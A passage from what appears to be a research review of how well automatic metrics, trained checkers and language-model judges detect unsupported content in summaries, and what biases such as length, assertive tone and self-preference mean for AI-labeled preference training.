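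Pagnoni and colleagues tested individual summaries, using their 2,250 labeled examples. They correlated each metric with the human judgments after removing differences between datasets and summarizers. Without this correction, a metric could do well simply by giving all XSum summaries low scores. The correlations were weak:

| Metric | Type | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | Similarity of word meanings | 0.27 |
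| FactCC | Trained entailment checker | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-1 | Word overlap | 0.14 |
| QAGS | QA | 0.06 |
| FEQA | QA | 0.00 |

FactCC had a higher rank correlation than BERTScore, 0.30 against 0.24. Its ordinary correlation was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.07 on XSum, where out-of-article errors are common. FactCC was almost no help with coreference and discourse-link errors. The two QA metrics did even worse on them, possibly because these metrics' questions focus on names and other entities.

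A year later, *TRUE* gave a better comparison of the two families. It converted 11 datasets, five of them on summarization, to a yes-or-no label for each text. It scored metrics by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Chance is 50 on a scale of 100. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters averaged 81.5, SummaC-ZS 81.4 and a version of Q² with equally large models 80.7. No other single metric in the main comparison exceeded 72.2. Averaging the scores of the top three metrics raised the result to 86.0, so entailment and QA metrics partly make different mistakes. On the five summarization datasets alone, the entailment classifier averaged 82.7 and Q² 77.9.

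The *SummEval* data are among these five. ROUGE's success at ranking systems did not carry over to individual summaries, where word overlap with the source scored 61.4 and the large entailment classifier scored 80.5. Some apparent metric failures in *TRUE* were errors in the human labels. Of 80 texts that all three leading metrics appeared to misjudge, 35 had a wrong label, compared with 10 of 100 texts chosen at random.

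### Do the rankings hold for newer summarizers?

Most of these labels are for summaries written by weak, old models. Tang and colleagues therefore combined nine datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The newest group came from BART, PEGASUS and T5, the best fine-tuned summarizers at the time. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with a separate cut-off for each dataset and age group.

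| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, oldest models | CNN/DailyMail, newest models | XSum, oldest models | XSum, newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail, every metric did worse on summaries from the newest models, and QAFactEval fell from first place to last in this group. Tang and colleagues attribute the metrics' earlier success to obvious errors in older models' summaries, such as repetition, that newer models rarely make. The metrics showed no such decline on XSum. DAE did best on the newest XSum summaries, with 73.1%. It checks individual grammatical relations, and its developers had trained it on human-labeled XSum summaries.

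The ranking also changed with the cut-off. When each metric used a single cut-off for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv dropped to 61.0% and QuestEval led with 70.2%, though the margins of error were 3 to 4 points.

The decline on CNN/DailyMail is a warning for preference training because the calculation of measured hallucination rates above assumed that the checker is equally accurate before and after training. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of faithful summaries, and 15% of summaries are unfaithful both before and after training. If training makes the errors subtler, so that the checker flags only 50% of unfaithful summaries instead of 70%, the measured hallucination rate falls from 19% to 16% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

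### Trained checkers in 2025 and 2026

More recent checkers learn from harder examples than FactCC did. For *MiniCheck*, the researchers split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences, and another version with one sentence left out, which usually removes the support for the claim. A checker that only matches the claim to the most similar sentence can't reliably tell the two documents apart. The team also removed sentences from real documents. Its best early model had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

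The same team created LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of human-labeled claims, most of them written by language models. It now has 11 datasets, including the newest AggreFact summaries, and its main score is the average balanced accuracy. A larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, scores 77.4%.

HalluGuard, a model with 4 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and scores 75.7%. It was trained on AI preferences. Bergeron and colleagues had a large and a small model judge the same claims and marked the large model's response as preferred. They kept a pair only if the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other language models also preferred its response. Training on about 75,000 such pairs raised the original model's score by only 1.9 points. Reasoning contributed more, since the score fell to 67.6% without it. *ThinknCheck* (2026)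 found an even larger effect in a model with 1 billion parameters, which scored 78.1% when trained to reason and 57.5% when trained without reasoning.

By November 2026, the best average on the public leaderboard was about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists five typed decision models, which return only probabilities, at the top. The paper's own system combines two such models with a general-purpose frontier model and reaches the same level. The 95% confidence interval for its score is about two points wide, so differences of a point mean little. The two decision models it uses accept about 89% of supported claims but catch only about 67% of unsupported ones.

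The systems are worse at checking news summaries of several sentences than their averages suggest. On AggreFact-CNN, the part of the benchmark that pairs such summaries with full articles, the six published systems with the highest averages score between 63.9% and 67.8%. MiniCheck-7B scores 65.5% and HalluGuard 61.1%. Wrong human labels explain some of the low scores, as *Averaging Bias* found unmarked errors in the same dataset.

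GauntletScore reaches 76.5% on these summaries, compared with 67.1% and 65.8% for its two decision models alone. It breaks each claim into parts and checks them separately, but much of the gain may come from the stronger frontier model. When Hobbs and Hinson gave that model whole claims in a smaller sample, their averages imply that it came within about two points of the full system on AggreFact-CNN.

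A checker that scores well on a benchmark may do poorly on other kinds of text. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, *ThinknCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B, no better than chance. *PremiseCheck* (2026) used the same model to find factual errors in peer reviews of research papers and reports an AUC of only 59.5. In finance, *FISCAL* (2025) reports plain accuracies of 59% to 72% on three datasets, which rose to between 63% and 87% after further training on financial examples. The summaries in LLM-AggreFact mostly cover news, interviews and meetings, so a checker for summaries of Reddit posts would need its own test against human labels.

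## Can a language model find unsupported content when told to look for it?

An AI labeler is usually a general-purpose language model. If it can't find unsupported content even when asked, it can't penalize that content when it compares two summaries. The simplest test is to give the model one source and one summary and tell it to look for errors.

### Asking directly

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could find unsupported content when told to look for it. Their short prompt defines hallucination as information that the article doesn't support. The model has to write a reason, then either copy out the first hallucinated passage it finds or write "none". The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum.

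On QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries of which about half contain a hallucination, GPT-5 Mini agreed with the human label on 86.0% of summaries and Gemini on 87.7%. On the 1,600 SummEval summaries, GPT-5 Mini agreed on 88.7% and Gemini on 86.9%. The SummEval result is less impressive than it looks, because a checker that accepted every summary would agree with 81.6% of the labels.

Some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the labels. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 disputed cases from QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 from SummEval. When both models reported an error in a summary labeled faithful, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. But the reviewers had read the models' reasons before deciding, which probably swayed them, and they never checked cases where the models' answers matched the label.

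In their manual review, Zhang and colleagues also found errors that human labelers had missed. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had a model suggest errors in 500 summaries labeled faithful, and confirmed that 128 of them contained at least one. Agreement with human labels can therefore understate how well a model detects errors.

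The prompt also affects how many errors a model finds. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,405 summaries with written descriptions of about 2,100 errors, and asked four models from 2024 to list every error in each summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 26% of the errors with only that instruction. It found 67% when told to reason step by step first, but the share of its reported errors that were real fell from 78% to 66%. Averaged over the four models, reasoning raised the share of errors found from 41% to 57%.

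The researchers also asked the models a yes-or-no question about whether the summary was consistent with the source. The models raised fewer false alarms than when they had to list every error, but they missed more unfaithful summaries. The researchers suggest that having to list every error makes a model read more thoroughly.

### Checking sentence by sentence

A prompt can force this thoroughness by requiring a verdict on every sentence. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, give the model the source and the summary's sentences and have it sort each sentence into one of nine categories, with a short reason. Seven are the error types of Pagnoni and colleagues, and the other two are "other error" and "no error". The faithfulness score is

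sentences marked "no error" / all sentences

A three-sentence summary with one clean sentence scores 33%. The score gives partial credit, but the individual verdicts would also allow the strict rule.

Song and colleagues tested the method on the summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues had labeled. Balanced accuracy for single sentences was 78.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86.4% with GPT-4 Turbo, 91.8% with GPT-4o and 92.0% with the open-weight Llama 3 70B. The models were much worse at naming the type of error. GPT-4 Turbo chose the correct type out of seven for 42% of the errors and GPT-4o for 53%, compared with 14% for random guessing. This matters little for preference training, because a labeler needs to notice errors but not classify them.

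FineSurE with GPT-4 Turbo loses its advantage over older metrics when scoring whole summaries. Its correlation with human scores was 0.83, the same as SummaC-Conv's and slightly below QAFactEval's 0.84. The mix of XSum and CNN/DailyMail summaries and the obvious errors of older models probably raised all three correlations.

Checking a summary claim by claim doesn't always work better than checking it whole. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared prompts on four datasets. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% balanced accuracy when it checked claims one by one, and 76.6% and 77.4% with two prompts for whole summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also found that splitting summaries into single facts gave worse results than free reasoning about the whole text. This may be because a claim loses its context when it stands alone. Splitting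 did help a small trained version of MiniCheck, which improved from 62.5% to 68.8%, so the best unit seems to depend on the checker.

### FaithBench, a test made of hard cases

Accuracy falls sharply on *FaithBench*. Bao and colleagues built it from a public leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. They ran five detectors (three trained checkers, plus GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges) on summaries by ten models. They kept source passages on which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Bao and colleagues report 66 passages after cleaning, while Tamber and colleagues describe the dataset as 75 articles with ten summaries each.

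Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if its most serious label was "unwanted" or "questionable". Balanced accuracy was close to guessing for every detector:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% |
| HHEM-2.1 (Vectara's own detector) | 55.7% |
| MiniCheck, best version tested | 55.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 54.2% |
| GPT-4 | 53.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.9% |

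The way the summaries were selected explains much of this. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, two or three of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy over many such summaries must be between 40% and 60%. GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck weren't used to select the summaries and did little better, so the summaries seem hard for other detectors too. Some of the passages were written to trick models, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

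A comparison by Tamber and colleagues shows how unusual the test is. They used the same prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, on all four datasets. On FaithBench, they kept only summaries that most annotators had called unwanted or consistent, leaving out the benign and questionable cases. The second model is OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high |
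|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, newest summarizers | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| RAGTruth, summaries only | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| TofuEval, meeting summaries | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| FaithBench | 62.5% | 63.3% |

A score near 50% on FaithBench therefore means that a model has trouble with cases on which other detectors disagree, not that it is guessing on ordinary summaries. Preference pairs contain both ordinary and disputed cases, in proportions that depend on the policy.

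### FaithJudge and its annotated examples

With a different prompt, o3-mini-high reached 68.8% on FaithBench, the best result of any method without examples. Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84.0% with FaithJudge, which adds human annotations to the prompt. When the judge checks one of an article's ten summaries, the prompt also includes the other nine, each with the passages that annotators marked as hallucinated, the related parts of the source, and the labels. FaithJudge also raised GPT-4o's score, to 79.5%.

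The judge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). With more examples in the prompt, it caught more hallucinations and rejected only slightly more consistent summaries. Combining the votes of several models didn't beat o3-mini-high alone.

These examples explain what counts as an error, and they also show the judge where errors are likely, because they come from the same article and models that summarize the same tricky passage are likely to make similar mistakes. If annotators have marked a confusion between two people in one summary, the judge can check for the same confusion in the next. The 84.0% therefore applies to a judge that has human annotations of other summaries of the same article.

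An AI labeler in preference training normally has no such notes. Annotating nine summaries of each Reddit post would take more human work than the comparisons the labeler replaces. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs annotated summaries of the same article. The method suits a fixed test set, which a developer could use to compare a policy before and after training.

### True additions and other subtle errors

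True statements that the source doesn't support are especially easy to miss. FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 summaries whose hallucinations annotators had called benign, which is defensible if a reader would welcome the addition. The benchmark by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, however, counted such additions as errors, and they were the most common type among the errors that all four models missed.

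In one example, the source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. The researchers suspected that models overlook such details because they learned them in training. To test this, human annotators took true additions that GPT-4o had missed and replaced them with false ones of the same kind, such as another asteroid's name. GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of the false additions. The source supported neither version, so GPT-4o seems to have checked these details partly against what it learned in training.

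This blind spot should matter more for news than for private posts, because a model can't already know the details of a private post. It might still accept a plausible guess about them.

False alarms had different causes. The models often failed to see that a statement followed from the source. They also reported details that the summary had merely left out, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary contained. A labeler that treated omissions as hallucinations would penalize short summaries, and so favor long ones even when told to judge only accuracy.

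Conversations add to the difficulty because a summary has to keep track of who said what. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. Some summaries swapped the order of turns, and others invented a speaker's reason for a request. Language models detected these errors only moderately well, though they found hallucinations more reliably when the prompt included the researchers' error definitions.

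There is less evidence on long sources. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) notes that the relevant information may be spread over thousands of tokens, and that most automatic metrics assume the whole source fits into the checker at once. The study tested metrics, not general-purpose judges. The results above come mainly from short texts. SummEval's articles average 359 words, and half of the FaithBench passages are between 106 and 380 words long. The results may carry over to Reddit posts of similar length, but not necessarily to reports or books.

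### How closely do recent judges match people?

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested newer models as judges. Language models had written the texts by turning short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, not by summarizing documents. The judges rated how faithful each text was to its facts on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers rated 540 texts themselves and used them to tune the judges' prompt, then rated another 108 as a fresh test.

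The kappa in the table is weighted, so large differences count more than small ones.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 texts | Same score | Within one point | Average gap in points | Kappa, 108 new texts | Same score, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 67.6% | 89.4% | 0.48 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 66.7% | 88.7% | 0.52 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
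| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 65.7% | 88.3% | 0.54 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 65.4% | 87.6% | 0.57 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 54.8% | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The first four rows are too close to rank with only 108 texts. DeepSeek was clearly worse, although the researchers had used it to tune the prompt. Each text had only one final human score, so the table doesn't show how closely two people would have agreed. The scores also penalized omissions and the wrong language, so the task was broader than finding hallucinations. None of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, though all knew the related Czech or Slovak.

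Good overall agreement can hide a bias that matters for a particular comparison. Some of the fact lists were true, and others contained false details that the researchers had swapped in. In both cases, the judges' task was to compare the sentences with the list. Kimi K3 scored sentences based on false lists 0.05 points lower on average than those based on true lists, and DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points lower. Kimi also gave higher scores than the human raters, by 0.35 points on true lists but only 0.16 on false ones. As in the asteroid example, the truth of a statement seems to affect a judgment that should depend only on the source.

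### When judges disagree

Two capable models can disagree widely about how often the same summarizer hallucinates. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluate 1,000 Bangla news summaries by a small 110-million-parameter model. GPT-5.2 flagged none as hallucinated and gave an average faithfulness score of 9.64 out of 10, while Claude flagged 25.5% and gave an average of 7.82.

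Five annotators then checked 200 of the summaries without knowing which judge had given which verdict. The judges had disagreed on half of these. In those cases, the annotators accepted Claude's verdict 84% of the time and GPT-5.2's 38% (they could accept both). Across all 200, Claude's hallucination labels matched the annotators' 82% of the time and GPT-5.2's 41%. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, and because the sample deliberately included many disputed cases, these rates don't apply to all 1,000 summaries. Still, the check strongly suggests that GPT-5.2 missed real errors.

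GPT-5.2's scores could still be useful for comparing summaries if faithful ones scored slightly higher than unfaithful ones (say, 9.8 versus 9.4), but the study doesn't report whether they did.

When asked to mark errors in hotel summaries, some language models marked too many and others too few. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had crowd workers and language models mark errors in 496 short promotional summaries of hotel descriptions. Each summary had two human annotators, which gave two full sets of annotations, with 320 and 315 marked passages. GPT-4o marked 556 passages, often with nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 178. o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. Telling the models to be more lenient, with an example of a correct summary, made them report more errors.

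The human annotations were a poor standard. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, while Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. When in-house experts reviewed a sample of the human annotations, slightly more than half of the marked passages contained no error. A model that marked fewer passages than the crowd workers could therefore have been more accurate. The evidence against GPT-4o is stronger, because it marked far more passages than the crowd workers, who already marked too many.

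The same model can flag too much in one setting and too little in another. GPT-4o over-flagged the hotel highlights, but when Peisakhovsky and colleagues gave it their plain instruction, it found only 35% of the errors. GPT-5 Mini was also too lenient in the study by Atasoy and colleagues. It accepted 19 of the reviewed summaries that both Gemini and the human label had marked as hallucinated, and the reviewers agreed with it on only one. Developers would have to measure this tendency for each combination of model, prompt and kind of text.

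### From finding an error to choosing a summary

Even a good detector leaves many comparisons undecided. Suppose a labeler checks both summaries of a pair separately, with the accuracy of FaithJudge, and exactly one of them is faithful. If its mistakes on the two are independent, it flags only the unfaithful one in

0.81 × 0.87

or about 70% of pairs. It flags only the faithful one in 2% to 3%. In the remaining 27% it flags both or neither, so length, coverage or style has to decide. Without annotated examples, and on cases as hard as those in FaithBench, the undecided share would probably be larger.

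A labeler given an overall preference prompt also isn't told to look for errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed most errors when it was told to list them but not told to reason first, and a labeler asked only which summary is better has even less reason to check each statement. If it does find an error, it still has to decide how much that error matters. In the landlord example, a labeler could notice the invented month and still choose summary A. The detection studies can't rule this out because no judge in them had to weigh an error against a summary's other qualities.

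## When an AI labeler compares two summaries, what does it reward?

Researchers usually rate an AI labeler by how often it picks the summary that people picked. Lee and colleagues measured this on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The largest PaLM 2 model (PaLM 2 L) matched the human choice on 78.0% of the pairs, the middle one (S) on 73.8% and the smallest (XS) on 62.7%. Random choice would give 50%. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of the comparisons in this dataset, so the largest model seems to do as well as a person.

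That comparison probably favors the model. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs where the human rater felt confident, while the human estimate covers the whole dataset. People most likely also agree more often on clear cases.

Changing the prompt made little difference to how often the labeler agreed with people. The largest model matched people on 76.1% of pairs when the prompt asked only which summary was better, on 77.4% when it also defined criteria such as accuracy and coverage, and on 78.0% when it asked for reasoning as well. These figures could mean that the labeler checks accuracy without being told to, that it fails to check even when told to, or that accuracy decides only a few of the pairs.

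### Why 78% can't settle the question

Suppose that in 20% of pairs one summary contains an invented detail, and people chose the other summary for that reason. A labeler that picks at random on these pairs and matches people on 85% of the rest scores

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 85% = 78%

Very different labelers can reach the same total:

| Agreement on pairs that turn on faithfulness | Agreement on all other pairs | Overall agreement |
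|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.5% | 78% |
| 50% | 85% | 78% |
| 0% | 97.5% | 78% |

The last labeler, which always picks the invented detail, is unrealistic because people agree on far fewer than 97.5% of pairs. The other two are believable, and one of them ignores faithfulness entirely.

The 20% is an assumption. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports an actual count for legal question answering. It compared pairs of answers using a fixed list of criteria, beginning with whether the model was right to answer or refuse, and recorded the first criterion that separated each pair. That criterion was faithfulness for 169 of 1,220 pairs, or 14%. The share among Reddit summaries could be quite different, but if it is similar, overall agreement depends mostly on things other than faithfulness.

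### People miss errors in confident text

Agreement with people is also a poor test of error detection if those people missed the errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. One of these, "inconsistency", means misrepresenting information in the request, which is close to an intrinsic hallucination.

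The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They then compared the crowd workers' answers with their own annotations of 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowd workers underreported factual errors and inconsistencies, and missed more of them in assertive texts than in cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. Being stricter than the crowd workers could explain why they found more errors overall, but it less easily explains the difference between the two writing styles.

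Overall ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Better answers may simply sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that a confident tone earns higher ratings. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same quality rating, though the two models differ in many other ways.

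If the people who rated the Reddit summaries had the same weakness, a labeler would lose a point for noticing an invented detail that the rater missed and gain one for missing it too.

### What the labeler wrote about its choices

With the default prompt, the labeler writes an explanation before it chooses a summary. Lee and colleagues print a few of these explanations, two of which concern accuracy.

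In one post, the writer has adopted kittens and wants the fee back because the agency's foster home infected them with "the parasite". The longer summary says the kittens were diagnosed with Giardia two days later, while the shorter one mentions only a parasite. The labeler chose the longer summary and described it as accurate. In the caption, the researchers call the Giardia detail a hallucination, so by their account the labeler rewarded an unsupported statement without noticing.

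The case is less clear than the caption suggests. The printed post may be an excerpt, since "the parasite" sounds as if the parasite had already been named. If the full post names Giardia, the labeler was right.

When the researchers let the labeler answer with more randomness, it preferred the shorter summary and praised it for including the Giardia diagnosis, which only the longer summary contains. The labeler didn't count the disputed diagnosis against a summary in either explanation. Random sampling generally made the labels worse. When the researchers averaged 16 such answers for each pair, agreement with people fell to 72.8%.

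In the other post, the writer worries about a girlfriend who hasn't started college yet. One summary attributes the worry to her "lack of college graduation", which is awkward and slightly inaccurate. The labeler looked for an error and rejected this summary for saying that she has graduated, but the summary doesn't say that. The choice is still reasonable, because the other summary correctly says that she hasn't started college.

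When the prompt included a worked example, the labeler called the awkward summary accurate and gave it 8 out of 10 for accuracy, but under the same heading it listed as a fault that the summary didn't mention that she hadn't begun college. This is a gap in coverage, and the labeler listed it again under coverage and overall quality, so the same omission counted three times.

These cases don't show how often such mistakes occur, because the researchers included them to illustrate other points. The labeler's explanation may also not reflect what drove its choice.

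### Padding and a confident tone

Experiments that change one feature of a summary give better evidence about what drives a choice. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote two versions of a summary with the same content. The researchers then padded one version with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. A judge that compares only content should not change its verdict after these edits.

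The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the altered summary's share of verdicts, from the least to the most affected judge.

| Prompt | Padding | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary is better overall? | 4–11 | 4–11 |
| The same, with accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria | 9–14 | 8–14 |
| Write down evidence for each criterion, then score, then rank | 0–2 | 0–2 |

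The judges were easier to sway when the prompt named the criteria, even though one of them was conciseness, which padding plainly violates. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give an assertive tone too much credit under criteria such as fluency. The result is a reason for caution about prompts like Lee and colleagues' "Detailed" prompt, which also lists criteria and then asks for a single choice.

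Having the judges write down evidence first nearly removed the effect. This may be partly because they then called 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs ties, which left few verdicts to sway. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also called 71% to 84% of these pairs ties when the prompt only named the criteria. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between judges may be noise.

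The padding also affected the judges' explanations. An automatic scorer found language that fitted the cue in 30% to 55% of explanations with the plain prompt, and in 48% to 70% with the named criteria. A judge can thus present extra length as extra detail, which is a reason to distrust an explanation that praises a long summary for its coverage unless someone has checked what the summary covers.

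Larger judges vary more. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of short answers to exam-style questions. One answer was correct, and GPT-4o planted a single error in the other, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. In one variant, they padded the wrong answer to about twice its length. In another, they rewrote the text in more formal language at a similar length.

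On the full set of 2,092 questions, most of the seven judges were right more than 90% of the time under most conditions. The researchers therefore also report results for 245 harder items, each of which at least one judge got wrong. The columns for formal wording and padding count an item only if the judge was right on both the original pair and the changed one.

| Judge | Invented fact | Formal wording | Wrong answer padded | Missing qualification |
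|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 77.5% | 70.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 73.9% | 32.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 36.7% | 20.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 15.9% | 10.6% | 62.8% |

A low score for padding doesn't by itself show that a judge prefers longer answers, because a judge that fails on the original pair also fails on the padded one. The gap between the two middle columns is more informative. Padding the wrong answer lowered Llama 3.3's score by about 42 points more than formal wording did, and GPT-4o's by 16 points more. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score no more than formal wording did. This fits what Lukassen and colleagues found, that several 2026 judges no longer reward padding, although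 an older model did.

The hard items exaggerate the differences because the researchers chose them based on the judges' own mistakes. The pairs also come without a source document, so a judge has to rely on its own knowledge to recognize an invented fact, whereas in summarization it can check the source.

The last column matters for short summaries. Judges that were good at detecting invented facts weren't always good at detecting missing qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on invented facts and second to last on missing qualifications, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on both. On 139 other hard items, created without reference to the judges' mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 80.8% of invented facts and 36.7% of omissions, while GPT-4o mini caught 26.9% and 51.7%. Only 30 of these items tested omissions, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a developer who picks a labeler by overall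 accuracy could get one that penalizes invention or one that penalizes omission, and the resulting summarizers might be quite different.

### Is a preference for longer summaries a bias?

A longer summary often covers more of the source, and a judge that prefers it for this reason is judging correctly. Padding experiments isolate the effect of length because the extra text adds no information. For ordinary texts, researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell whether a judge is rewarding length or coverage.

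Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings for this. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, 200 of which asked for news summaries, and the same nine models scored all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated every answer. The researchers then fitted an equation of roughly this form:

judge's score = judge's usual level + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

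Longer texts got higher raw scores. When the researchers added length to the equation, the link between length and score effectively disappeared, because the human scores already accounted for it. The judges rewarded longer texts about as much as people did.

This doesn't establish that the reward was fair, because people may also overrate long texts. If they do, their scores contain the same bias, and the equation counts it as quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people and judges share any such preferences. The finding is therefore about whether judges favor length more than people do. It also comes from scores for single texts, and a judge may behave differently when comparing a long summary with a short one.

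Even a completely fair reward for coverage can favor hallucination, because an invented detail looks like coverage until someone checks it. Suppose a labeler gives c points for every detail that it takes to be genuine and subtracts e points for every detail that it recognizes as invented. If it recognizes an invented detail with probability d, adding one changes the score on average by

(1 − d) × c − d × e

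This is positive whenever d is below c / (c + e). If the penalty for an error equals the credit for a genuine detail, inventing details is rewarded on average unless the labeler catches at least half of them. If the penalty is three times the credit, the labeler must catch at least a quarter.

Measured detection rates can be above or below 50%. In tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 26% of the errors with one prompt and 67% with another. The second kitten explanation is one example of the mechanism, if the caption is right that the post doesn't mention Giardia.

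### Do judges favor their own writing?

The same equation measures self-preference with γ, the bonus a judge gives its own texts over other texts that people rated equally good. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own texts a positive bonus. The older Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own texts down, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favored texts by other models from the same company.

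These effects are small in absolute terms, but so are the differences between good models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about the size of the bias. Most judges showed weaker self-preference on summaries than on open questions. The researchers note that the summarization data are older and may have appeared in the judges' training data.

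Self-preference affects a training label only if one summary resembles the labeler's own writing more than the other does. If both summaries come from the same policy, the effect largely cancels out. Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 pairs from OpenAI's dataset, so neither summary was PaLM 2's own. The risk is greater when developers mix summaries from several models and use one of those models, or a closely related one, as the labeler.

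### Human-written or model-written summaries?

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether AI judges prefer the work of people or of models. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine models, most of them small, choose between a human-written summary and a model-written one. To reduce the effect of length, they used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and asked the summarizing models for about 100 words. The judging prompt asked for the best summary and gave no criteria. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same summary both times.

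The human summary rarely won, and the judges even preferred summaries by a model with 1 billion parameters. All but the smallest judge chose the model-written summary more often when the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases. When the summaries were very similar, the judges mostly picked the same position twice. In this study, the larger judges tended to choose the second summary and the smaller ones the first, the opposite of the pattern among the PaLM 2 models.

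Part of the trend would appear with any judge, because there is little reason to prefer one of two nearly identical texts. It is more telling that model-written summaries won when the texts differed. Fang and colleagues treat this as bias, but nobody checked whether the human summaries were better. Reference summaries for news articles can be poor, and most of those in XSum contain unsupported content, so a judge that rejected one could be right.

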